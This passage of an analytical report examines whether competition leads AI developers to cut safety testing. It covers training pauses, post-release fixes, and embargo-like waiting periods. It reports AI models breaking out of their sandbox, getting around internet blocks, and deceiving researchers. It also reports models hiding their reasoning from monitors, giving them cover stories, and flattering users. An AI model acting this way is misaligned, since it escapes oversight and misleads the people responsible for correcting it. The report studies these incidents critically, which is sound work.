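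| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | To gather more evidence that its safeguards worked |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6 Astra | Delay reported 7 August, release on 3 September | Astra's hacking abilities |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most advanced models | 20 September to 1 October | Models had got around an internet block |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancellation confirmed 28 September | The model fell short on safety |
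| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, November to January | To improve security and alignment |

OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and earns rewards for doing well on tasks, after its models broke into Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models also broke into four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how engineers cut risky training jobs off from the internet and removed shared services that a model might exploit. They also extended their monitoring, which had covered only some of the training runs in which models used software tools.

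Under the new system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the job unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored, which is a substantial and continuing expense for a company that competes on computing power.

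OpenAI was also partly following its own rules. Fortune reports that OpenAI had committed in its framework to pausing development at the Critical threshold, the level of hacking ability that Astra seemed to be approaching. If so, a written rule helped even though rivals were close and the same document included a clause that made allowances for them.

It is hard to say how long OpenAI delayed Astra itself, because the original launch date was unclear. Axios reported the slowdown on 7 August, and OpenAI launched the model 27 days later, along with its *Safety overview* (2026). The actual delay could have been shorter or longer than 27 days.

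### A pause in training with launches in the middle

The September pause shows that a halt in training may have little effect on what customers see. Condon (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, that OpenAI decided to pause training hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. In one incident, agents reposted information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet without being asked.

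The dates suggest that the suspension had a different cause. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day suspension, so it must have stopped around 20 September, before OpenAI made that disclosure on 25 September. Radar Digital attributes the suspension to experimental models that had exploited a flaw in DNS, the internet's address system, to reach outside services. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI barred internet access for frontier training before restarting it, which fits that explanation better.

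During those 11 days, OpenAI launched two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the company as releasing models "at breakneck speed". The launches were consistent with the pause, because those models were ready and the pause concerned their successors. But anyone who knew about only the pause or only the launches would have had a misleading picture of what OpenAI was doing.

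### A model that was unsafe and perhaps also unfinished

The clearest case of a company giving up a release is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October but confirmed on 28 September that it wouldn't, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, particularly at working without human help, and OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release it.

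Companies also delay models that aren't good enough, and such delays aren't evidence of whether a company will put safety ahead of competition. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is hard to classify. Gangwar reports that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks. These faults were dangerous, but they would also have made the product worse for customers who pay for an agent to work alone, so OpenAI might have held the model back even if it cared only about sales.

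A cleaner test would be a model that customers would love but that is dangerous mainly to other people, such as one that does everything its user asks and is very good at designing pathogens. Astra is closer to this. Its hacking skill was part of its appeal. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced uses to a small group of testers, then released the model to everyone else with safeguards it considered sufficient.

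### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces Amodei's announcement of the delay in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models would need a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. It mainly wanted to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the decision.

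He called the delay very substantial, because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only about 12 to 23 per cent of a six-to-twelve-month lead over China. The delay is therefore easier for Anthropic to accept if it is mostly worried about China than if it is worried about OpenAI.

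Of all the cases, this one fits worst with the view that competition always outweighs caution. Anthropic had no public embarrassment to respond to, and it had dropped the commitment that might have forced it to stop. But the evidence is still thin. The delay was due to run into January, so its outcome was not yet known. Training also starts late for ordinary reasons, such as missing chips or unprepared data, and outsiders can't tell how much of the six weeks Anthropic would have lost anyway. METR's team inside the company might be able to find out by comparing the planned start date with what the engineers were ready to do.

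Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to help build stronger ones. This is a smaller sacrifice that needn't delay any launch, but it recurs with each new model. If the company had a new internal model every three months, it would do that work without its newest model about 15 per cent of the time.

### Staff who don't want the strongest models released

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told her that both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Many employees no longer believed it could be done. According to her sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a cover story, and were difficult or impossible to contain in internal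 tests.

Some employees wanted the companies to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Others thought the companies should stop training new ones, and some believed the problems could be fixed. Several of those who knew the models feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

The story had more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for a story like this, and they apparently came from both companies. But they were anonymous, and alarmed people have more reason to talk to a reporter than others do. The story is good evidence of a serious argument, but not of how many staff were on each side. It also suggests that the companies were holding back more than their announcements indicated, though being unable to make a model safe yet is different from choosing not to sell one that is ready.

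Keeping a model inside the company would end the race to release it, but the race to build the next one could continue. The developer could also still use the model internally. Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, came from an unreleased version of Claude. A developer that withholds a release therefore gives up less than it seems to, and removes less of the danger.

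Anthropic's spokesperson made much the same point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said it might hold back a model "even when it costs us". OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

### Whether rivals took advantage

If one company pauses, its rivals could use the time to get ahead. The best example is Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI then released GPT-5.5, which had its own safeguards but seemed about as good at cyberattacks, so Anthropic's caution kept that level of ability off the public market for only two weeks.

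In August, Anthropic at first declined to slow down, insisting that its safety measures were good enough for it to continue, and OpenAI announced a pause days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In the week OpenAI finally launched Astra, Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

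None of this shows that rivals sped up. If three rivals each release a notable model about every six weeks, at random times, a two-week pause will on average contain one release, and the chance of two or more is about 26 per cent. To detect a change, researchers would need to study many more pauses and track releases for months after each one, because a rival that sped up training while OpenAI was paused wouldn't have a new model to release until later.

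Rivals may not have known about these pauses at the time. OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause after it was over, and the September one several days after it began. Anthropic's delay became widely known on 30 November, when Lotz (2026) reported it in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A secret pause doesn't prompt rivals to speed up, but it also keeps them from joining it. In *Racing to Ruin*, companies that can't quickly see whether the others have stopped end up in a war of attrition.

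By the autumn, Anthropic's and OpenAI's positions had moved closer together. In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* because he had concluded that AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer. He warned that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom instead of the race to the top that Anthropic had hoped for. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman agreed that superintelligence needed limits. They viewed competition more favourably, saying that it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

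OpenAI's August pause may have made it easier for Anthropic to slow down later, much as players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment tended to match an opponent's last move. But both companies were also reacting to the same summer of incidents and rapid progress, so they may have slowed down independently.

### Whether only leaders can afford to wait

These cases refute the crudest version of the race argument, that no developer will give up weeks of work while a rival is close. They are consistent with a more careful version, in which competitors will wait if the penalty for a mistake is large enough, as outlets do in Shahanaghi's model when they hold a story for confirmation. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could expect another one to be traced to it quickly, and Condon describes lawmakers pressing the companies to slow down. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares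 to the public, so a second disaster would have been unusually expensive. OpenAI's training pauses look much like a competitor's response to a higher penalty for carelessness.

The cases also can't show how long the companies would have waited if they had no rivals. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, after putting new requirements in place. Without competition, it might have done the same, or it might have spent six months checking that the requirements worked.

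The companies that paused were two of the leaders, which may matter. The experimental evidence that players who are ahead take fewer risks is shaky, but the idea is plausible, since a company with a lead can delay a release without immediately falling behind. Another explanation is that the developers with the strongest models are the first to reach dangerous thresholds, so they are the first to have a reason to stop. A company six months behind might look reckless for never pausing when it had never built a model that required a pause.

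The two explanations could be tested if a company in third or fourth place built a model as dangerous as Astra after the leaders had released theirs. The follower would probably release its model if developers pause only when they are far enough ahead, but would probably hold it back if they pause because their models are dangerous. OpenAI's clause about rivals was written for roughly the follower's position, so a developer with a similar clause could use it as an excuse not to pause.

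Some critics think even the leaders' pauses are far too short to matter. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks such a long slowdown would probably require an international agreement. He wants developers to pause as soon as possible, for much longer than any company has offered, and governments to negotiate. But if China seemed determined to race regardless, he would want American companies to resume as slowly as they could "without losing to China".

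## Whether mistakes can be put right after release

A rushed release does less damage if the developer can fix its mistakes quickly. OpenAI's iterative deployment and much online journalism rely on this. In Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, Maier, whose survey asked people quoted in the news about errors, cites the writer Mathew Ingram's view that "it is fine to publish something short, then update, edit and correct". Whether that is a good policy depends on how soon somebody notices the mistake and how much of the harm a fix can undo.

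### How often newspapers correct their mistakes

In 2007, Maier looked for published corrections to 1,220 stories from ten American dailies. A main source had found at least one factual error in each story. The papers had corrected 23 of the stories, slightly under 2 per cent. None of the ten corrected even 5 per cent, according to Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected* (2007). The stories contained 2,615 errors, so if each correction fixed a single error, the papers corrected fewer than 1 per cent of them.

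Part of the reason is that only about one source in ten contacted the newspaper. Many thought the error too small to matter, while others expected a correction to do little good or feared that the newspaper would retaliate. But complaining hardly helped. Of the 130 stories in which sources said they had reported errors, the newspapers corrected four, or 3 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent of the rest. With so few corrections, the difference could easily be due to chance.

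These figures probably make newspapers look worse than they are. Maier relied on sources to say what was wrong, and the reporters might have disagreed. Most of the errors in his larger survey were also minor. Newspapers seemed more likely to correct egregious errors and front-page stories, but 23 corrections are too few to be sure.

News organisations correct more errors when they try harder. When National Public Radio, an American broadcaster, adopted a vigorous corrections policy, it posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years. Its journalists probably weren't making over 20 times as many errors, so the policy likely explains most of the increase. The New York Times printed about one correction a day in 1982 and nearly nine a day in 2004.

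An editor can fix an online article in seconds, but the fix may reach only people who read the article afterwards. Some news organisations "scrub" their mistakes, sometimes by removing an entire story without explanation. People who read the first version then have no reason to stop believing it. Published corrections can be unhelpful too. Bugeja and Peterson found that only 30 per cent of corrections gave the date of the error and very few explained how it had happened, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Forget the Error*.

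A false claim can also keep some influence over people who have seen the correction. In a 2020 meta-analysis of 32 studies, Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections did not, on average, remove this influence entirely, although what remained was small. Corrections worked less well after a delay, or when the claim came from a credible source. Both conditions apply when a respected newspaper takes a week to admit a mistake.

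Editors may have less to lose from admitting mistakes than they fear. The European Journalism Observatory cites studies in which American readers appreciated corrections and saw them as a way for newspapers to regain credibility. But readers might tell researchers this and still lose faith in a newspaper that admits ten errors a day.

### A false bankruptcy and a correction 36 minutes later

Even a very fast correction can come too late. On 8 September 2008, a reporter for a newsletter about troubled companies searched the web for bankruptcies and found a 2002 article about United Airlines on a Florida newspaper's site. The page carried a date from that week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco* (2008). The reporter sent a summary to Bloomberg's service for traders. The article mentioned a share price of 97 cents, but United was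 by then trading at about 12 dollars, so a careful reader could have seen that the article was old.

Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, reconstructed what happened to the shares. The times are approximate:

| Time | What happened | United's share price |
|---|---|---|
| 10:53 | The summary reaches Bloomberg's service | $11.85 |
| 10:57 | The price starts to fall sharply | |
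| 11:00 | The price reaches its lowest point | $3.00 |
| 11:03 | A headline appears on Bloomberg News terminals | |
| 11:07 | The Nasdaq exchange halts trading | About $8 |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg reports United's denial | |
| 11:29 | Bloomberg publishes a correction | |
| 12:30 | Trading resumes | About $11.25 |
| Close | | $10.92 |

At the lowest point, the shares had lost 76 per cent of their value since the previous close. Bloomberg's correction came 36 minutes after the summary, but the price had hit bottom within seven minutes, before the Bloomberg News headline appeared. Someone who sold 1,000 shares at that moment received $3,000 for shares worth $10,920 at the end of the day. Nasdaq reportedly didn't plan to cancel the trades (ABA Journal, *Will Misdated Report About United Airlines Bring Legal Consequences?*, 2008). Whoever bought the shares gained what the seller lost, but that gain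 did not compensate the seller.

The false report also seems to have kept affecting share prices after anyone could have known it was false. Carvalho and colleagues used movements in the stock market, airline shares and the oil price to estimate what United's shares would otherwise have been worth. The shares didn't return to that level until the seventh day. This was the week before the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, so other worries could have kept the price low, but adding a measure of American banks' health barely changed the estimate. Shares in four other big American airlines fell by between 26 and 32 per cent at worst on the day of the report, and ended it 2.5 to 5.3 per cent down.

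The reporter apparently thought the story was new, so this wasn't a decision to publish first and check later. The correction failed because traders acted on the report within minutes. An AI agent with access to a company's bank account could do damage just as fast.

### Withdrawing a flattering model

A developer can replace a model for every user if the model runs on the developer's own computers. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. The company admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse.

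OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the reward signal that had limited flattery.

OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. None of them measured flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The standard question sets gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose the good numbers over their impressions and released the update.

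Another week of the same tests would probably not have helped, because users' approval had helped mislead OpenAI. The company blamed gaps in its tests and its own decision to release, not a shortage of time. The case is therefore good evidence of how quickly a developer can repair a mistake, though little can be learned from it about racing.

OpenAI began sending out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Many people complained that the model was supporting what VentureBeat (2025) called "outright delusions and destructive ideas". By Sunday, the company was sure something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. About five days passed between the first release and full withdrawal.

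That was quick for a product that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had 500 million weekly users. It helped that the fault appeared in ordinary conversations, where huge numbers of people could notice it, and that OpenAI still had the earlier version. But if somebody had quit a job or stopped taking medicine that weekend because the model encouraged it, the rollback would not have undone the decision.

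OpenAI hadn't announced the update beforehand because it expected people to notice little difference. Its later account was better because it explained when and how the mistake happened. Few of the newspaper corrections that Bugeja and Peterson studied did this. The company also promised to treat faults in a model's personality as a reason to block a launch and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release.

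### Eleven months without a filter

A mistake that users have no reason to report can last much longer. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not been running on some of its traffic for eleven months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

The filters are classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. From May 2025 to April 2026, they did not run on the platforms through which contractors give Anthropic feedback on its models. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the records that would have alerted someone. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic admitted that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

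Anthropic could check for harm later only because it still had the transcripts. It had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message that people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises in which testers tried to get dangerous answers. The gap therefore seems to have done little harm, although the model may have missed something.

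The fault lasted about 60 times as long as the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o, which annoyed many of the people who encountered it. A contractor who got an answer to a dangerous question, by contrast, had no reason to complain.

Most of the harm from faults like this can occur before the developer notices them. Suppose two faults each harm 100 people a day, and the developer needs two days to repair either one. If it notices the first after three days, 500 people are harmed. If it notices the second after 330 days, 33,200 are. An extra week of testing with an even chance of catching either fault before release would set the developer back a week against its rivals in both cases, but it would spare 250 people on average in the first case and 16,600 in the second.

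### Why nobody can recall released weights

OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update because the model ran on machines it controlled. Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download and run the model. The developer can later delete the weights from its website and offer a better version, but downloaded copies still work just as well, and it can't make anybody switch. "If this was an open source model, you can't roll these things back," a commentator named Roetzer said after the episode, according to the Marketing AI Institute.

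Suppose 10,000 people download a model on the first day. The developer then discovers that the model is dangerously good at designing pathogens and asks everyone to delete it, and 99.9 per cent do. Ten copies remain, and any of their owners can pass the file on. Those ten people are also more likely than the other 9,990 to want the model for designing pathogens.

The developer also loses its other ways to fix mistakes. It can't filter the conversations of somebody running the model at home, look through them afterwards as Anthropic did, or ban that person. People with some technical skill can also train the model not to refuse harmful requests. A developer whose model weights are stolen faces the same problem, except that fewer people may have the file at first.

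Open weights do make some repairs easier. Outside researchers can examine the model directly and may find faults the developer missed. They can also publish a fixed version without waiting for permission, and companies that host the model can move their customers to it. This helps a lot with ordinary faults, such as bad code, because the people affected want the repair, but it doesn't stop someone from deliberately keeping the old version.

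If a model can't do anything much more harmful than the models people already have, publishing its weights adds little risk, and the developer would have little reason to recall it. But the developer makes this judgment once, and it has to hold for as long as copies exist. Two years later, somebody may build software that lets the same weights do things no tester saw them do. If the model were hosted, the developer could respond by adding a safeguard or retiring it.

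### Correcting what a company said about a model

Fixing a model doesn't correct what the developer told people about it. OpenAI made its changes to the system card for GPT-6 Astra within three weeks of the launch. Errors in Anthropic's risk reports, which assess the dangers of its models over months rather than at a single launch, have taken longer to be discovered.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or the company's weaker models causing a catastrophe by automating research. Three months later, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and badly framed, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low partly because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release. For example, its own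 tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do such research, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. METR expected Anthropic to amend the public report.

The filter gap led to a more serious revision in August, when Anthropic changed its February verdict on known chemical and biological weapons for the worse. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade". The filters had been off when Anthropic published the February report, so the verdict had relied on a safeguard that was partly missing.

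Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from very low to low. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 attributes this to greater uncertainty after incidents in hacking tests. A company that revises a judgment after learning something new isn't necessarily admitting that it was careless before, and critics who treat every revision as such an admission give companies a reason not to revise.

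The disagreement over how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is harder to classify. In August the company said publicly that AI was making the work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the same report. There it put its central estimate just below two and thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

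METR read the private version of Anthropic's risk report and calculated that one of its leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. It judged "roughly two" more informative than "less than two", which in effect means that the public report understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

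The public statement wasn't false, since 1.97 is less than two, but nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell the two figures apart. METR estimated the acceleration for October at about two but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or three. The fault in the August report was that its public version would have made readers think Anthropic was surer of its position than it was.

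In the 83 days between the August report and METR's review, Anthropic published system cards for two new releases. The later one, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, still said that the company's measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace because of AI. A customer or official relying on the August report that autumn could not have known what the private version said. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, after METR published its findings, Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

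Outsiders often can't find an error in a risk report unless the company shows them the evidence. To its credit, Anthropic showed METR the private version of its risk report. However, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company had the right to veto their October review of another part of the report. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. A less cooperative company could leave a misleading report uncorrected by not inviting anyone to check it.

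### Which models can wait for repairs

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers reversible threats from the company's internal use of models separately from irreversible ones. For public releases, it is useful to make the same distinction and also to consider how soon a harm appears. The entries below are rough judgments, and all but the last assume that the developer hosts the model.

| Harm | How soon it is likely to appear | How much can be undone |
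|---|---|---|
| A coding model breaks a website's layout | Hours | Nearly all of it |
| An agent deletes files or sends money to the wrong account | Minutes to days | Only what a backup or a bank can restore |
| A chatbot flatters its users | Days | The model's behaviour, but not what users did on its advice |
| A system card or risk report misleads readers | Weeks to months | The text, but not the decisions people based on it |
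| A model helps someone break into a company's network | Days, or never | The security hole, but not the theft of data |
| A safeguard against biological weapons fails | Months, or never | The safeguard, but not what a user learned |
| Published weights turn out to have a dangerous ability | At any time, perhaps years later | Almost nothing |

A developer can reasonably release a model first and fix it later if it hosts the model, can quickly restore an earlier version, and expects only faults that users will notice and mostly recover from. Many updates to chatbots and coding assistants meet these conditions, provided that tests have found no new dangerous abilities. For these updates, a one-week trial with a small group of volunteers may prevent more harm than two extra weeks of testing. The GPT-4o update nearly met these conditions, but some of the harm it caused may still have been permanent.

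Relying on fixes after release is wrong for a model that might give serious help with a biological weapon, and for publishing the weights of any highly capable model whose dangerous abilities testers haven't measured well. In both cases the developer has to check the model before anyone outside gets access, however close its rivals are.

Agents that act on their own are in between, and a developer can move some of them into the safer group by adding safeguards. The developer could hold large payments for a day, back up every file an agent touches, and require a person's approval before the agent publishes anything. A customer who notices a mistake the next morning would then still have time to stop the payment or restore the files. Without such safeguards, an agent's first mistake could be as hard to reverse as the sale of United's shares at three dollars.

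## Embargoes, and agreed or imposed waiting periods for AI models

Some models need thorough checks before anyone outside the developer can use them, but a developer that delays a release to do those checks may lose customers to a rival that skips them. It would lose much less if every developer had to wait. Science reporters have worked under a similar rule, the embargo, for decades.

### How a journal embargo works

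Several days before a scientific journal such as Nature publishes a paper, its press office sends the paper to registered reporters, usually with a summary and the scientists' contact details. The reporters can interview the scientists and other specialists, but they agree not to publish anything before a set time, which is the same for every outlet. If a reporter publishes early, the journal stops sending that reporter papers in advance.

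An embargo removes most of the scoop value, the gain from being first rather than second. In the earlier example, a story was 60 per cent likely to be true, its readership was worth 1, and the penalty for an error was 1.2. When two outlets raced, publishing immediately was worth 0.52 and waiting for confirmation only 0.30. If they must instead publish at the same time, share the readers equally, and have long enough to find out whether the story is true, an outlet that checks can still expect 0.30. One that doesn't check can expect 0.22 if its rival checks and 0.02 if its rival doesn't, so checking is now the better choice either way.

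Each outlet could still cheat by checking the story and then publishing an hour early. It would then get all the readers of a true story instead of half, a gain of 0.30. But if losing advance access lowers an outlet's payoff by 0.1 on each later story, a ban covering four stories is enough to make cheating unprofitable.

The threat works because reporters can't easily get the paper from anyone but the journal. Scientists have their own reason to keep quiet, because under the Ingelfinger rule, which the New England Journal of Medicine adopted in 1969, a journal may refuse a paper whose findings have already appeared elsewhere. The embargo collapses when news gets out by another route. The Observer reported the cloning of Dolly the sheep on 23 February 1997, four days before Nature published the paper, and other outlets ran the story without waiting.

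### Whether reporters use the extra time

Journals argue that reporters make fewer mistakes when embargoes give them days to prepare. Vincent Kiernan, a science journalist and researcher, is the best-known sceptic. For his book *Embargoed Science* (2006), he surveyed 25 American daily newspapers and interviewed reporters. He concluded that embargoes encourage pack journalism, in which newspapers all cover the same studies from the same few journals at the same time. An embargo removes the reward for publishing first, but editors still don't want to miss a story they know every rival will have.

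Kiernan also argued that embargoes shield reporters from healthy competition and make their coverage less critical. The journals get a burst of publicity at a time they choose. Reporters who spend each week covering the latest embargoed papers have less time to find out, for example, that a laboratory has been hiding failed experiments.

Reporters who have time to check don't necessarily do so. Sumner and colleagues (2014), in the BMJ, compared British universities' press releases about health research with the news stories that followed. When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, 81 per cent of the stories did too, compared with 18 per cent when it didn't. The study didn't separate embargoed stories from others, so it can't show whether embargoes improve accuracy. But it suggests that many reporters use their time to rewrite press releases rather than check them, and an AI developer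 could similarly waste a compulsory test period.

### Locked rooms and isolated analysts

Governments have used a stricter form of embargo for economic statistics that move markets. For its monthly jobs report, the US Department of Labor used to shut reporters in a room at 8 a.m., cut their outside connections and give them the figures. They had half an hour to read the figures and write their stories before officials let them transmit. This arrangement, called a lock-up, prevents early publication even by a reporter who would give up future access for a scoop.

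If the Supreme Court had locked reporters in with its health-care ruling for 15 minutes in 2012, CNN's producer would have reached the third page before anyone could broadcast. But a lock-up only postpones the race to publish. Some outlets sold the Labor Department's jobs figures to high-speed traders, who could profit from getting them a fraction of a second early, and the department decided to ban computers from the room. It stopped holding lock-ups in 2020.

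On the night of the 2000 presidential election, American television networks called Florida for Al Gore shortly before 8 p.m. Eastern time and withdrew the call about two hours later. At about 2.16 a.m. Fox News called the state, and with it the presidency, for George W. Bush. Four other networks followed within minutes, and all of them had to retract that call too. Reviewers whom CNN hired to investigate described the night as "a collective drag race on the crowded highway of democracy". The networks shared most of their data, so a rival's call gave them very little new information about the votes. The Associated Press, which had much the same information, never made the call for Bush.

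Networks responded by keeping the analysts who make the calls from seeing competitors' broadcasts. The network still gains as much from being first, but an analyst who doesn't know that Fox has called a state can't copy Fox or rush because of its call.

Isolation seems to have helped, though the evidence is thin. In 2020 Fox called Arizona for Joe Biden on election night and the Associated Press did so a few hours later, while ABC, CBS, CNN and NBC waited nine days. In 2000 those four networks had followed Fox's call in Florida almost immediately. But by 2020 the networks had also improved their statistical methods, and they remembered their mistake in Florida, so these may also explain why they waited.

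AI companies could copy part of this by keeping the planned launch date from the staff who decide whether test results are good enough, and by having those staff report their verdict before executives discuss rivals. Keeping news of a rival's launch from them would be harder, since they work in the industry and would hear about it.

### An agreement between companies

A journal can enforce an embargo because it controls early access to papers that reporters want. No one has similar control over AI releases, because each developer trains its own model and can release it whenever it likes. To enforce an embargo the way a journal does, someone would have to be able to withhold something that every developer wants.

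Developers could agree with one another to wait before releasing models. But in the United States, the main competition law, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay products might well count as one. A concern for safety is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had forbidden engineers to bid against one another on price because it feared that such bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that the law "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad".

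Competitors have more freedom to set technical standards together than to agree on when to launch. A shared list of tests, with each company free to launch once its model passes, would be much safer legally than a meeting to compare launch dates. European law can also penalize rivals for agreeing to hold a technology back. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of 875 million euros for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement to test more has a better purpose, but the companies would still be giving up one way of competing.

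A government could remove much of the competition-law risk that AI companies would face if they agreed to delay releases. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the US president can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and a company that follows one is given a legal defence against competition claims. Officials used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. The Supreme Court held in a 1940 price-fixing case that officials' tacit approval would not have protected the oil companies involved, so informal approval isn't enough.

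The closest thing to an industry agreement so far is the White House Accord of 29 September 2026. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord says developers should monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and report to an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

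None of the reported terms requires anyone to delay a release or to test for a minimum number of days. The accord binds only its six signatories. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The accord's main contribution to testing is the outside audit. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor could find out that a company had cut its testing short, but only afterwards.

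Trump told reporters that the companies in the accord are "really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals can easily police a promise about launch dates, because launches are public, but not one about the quality of testing unless an insider reports on it. A company that suspects its competitors of cheating also has a reason to cheat. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center instead wants liability and regulation that change "the race dynamics" (quoted in Duball).

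### A fixed minimum test period

A law could require every developer to wait a set number of days between the final checkpoint and release. American merger law has a similar rule. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days before completing it, and officials can extend the wait by asking for more information.

Suppose the law required developers to wait 20 business days, the figure in the European code of practice, between finishing a model and releasing it. If one developer finished on Monday 1 March and another on Monday 8 March, they could release their models on 29 March and 5 April, public holidays aside. Unlike news outlets under an embargo, they wouldn't release at the same time, and the faster developer would keep its one-week lead. But neither could release earlier by testing less. They would compete instead to finish training sooner, which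 is how the first developer got its lead.

Someone would have to verify when the waiting period began. Launch dates are public, but only the developer knows when it finished a model. The developer could register a digital fingerprint of the weights with an outside body on the first day of testing, and an auditor could confirm at launch that the released weights matched it. This would also show whether testers had examined the version that customers received.

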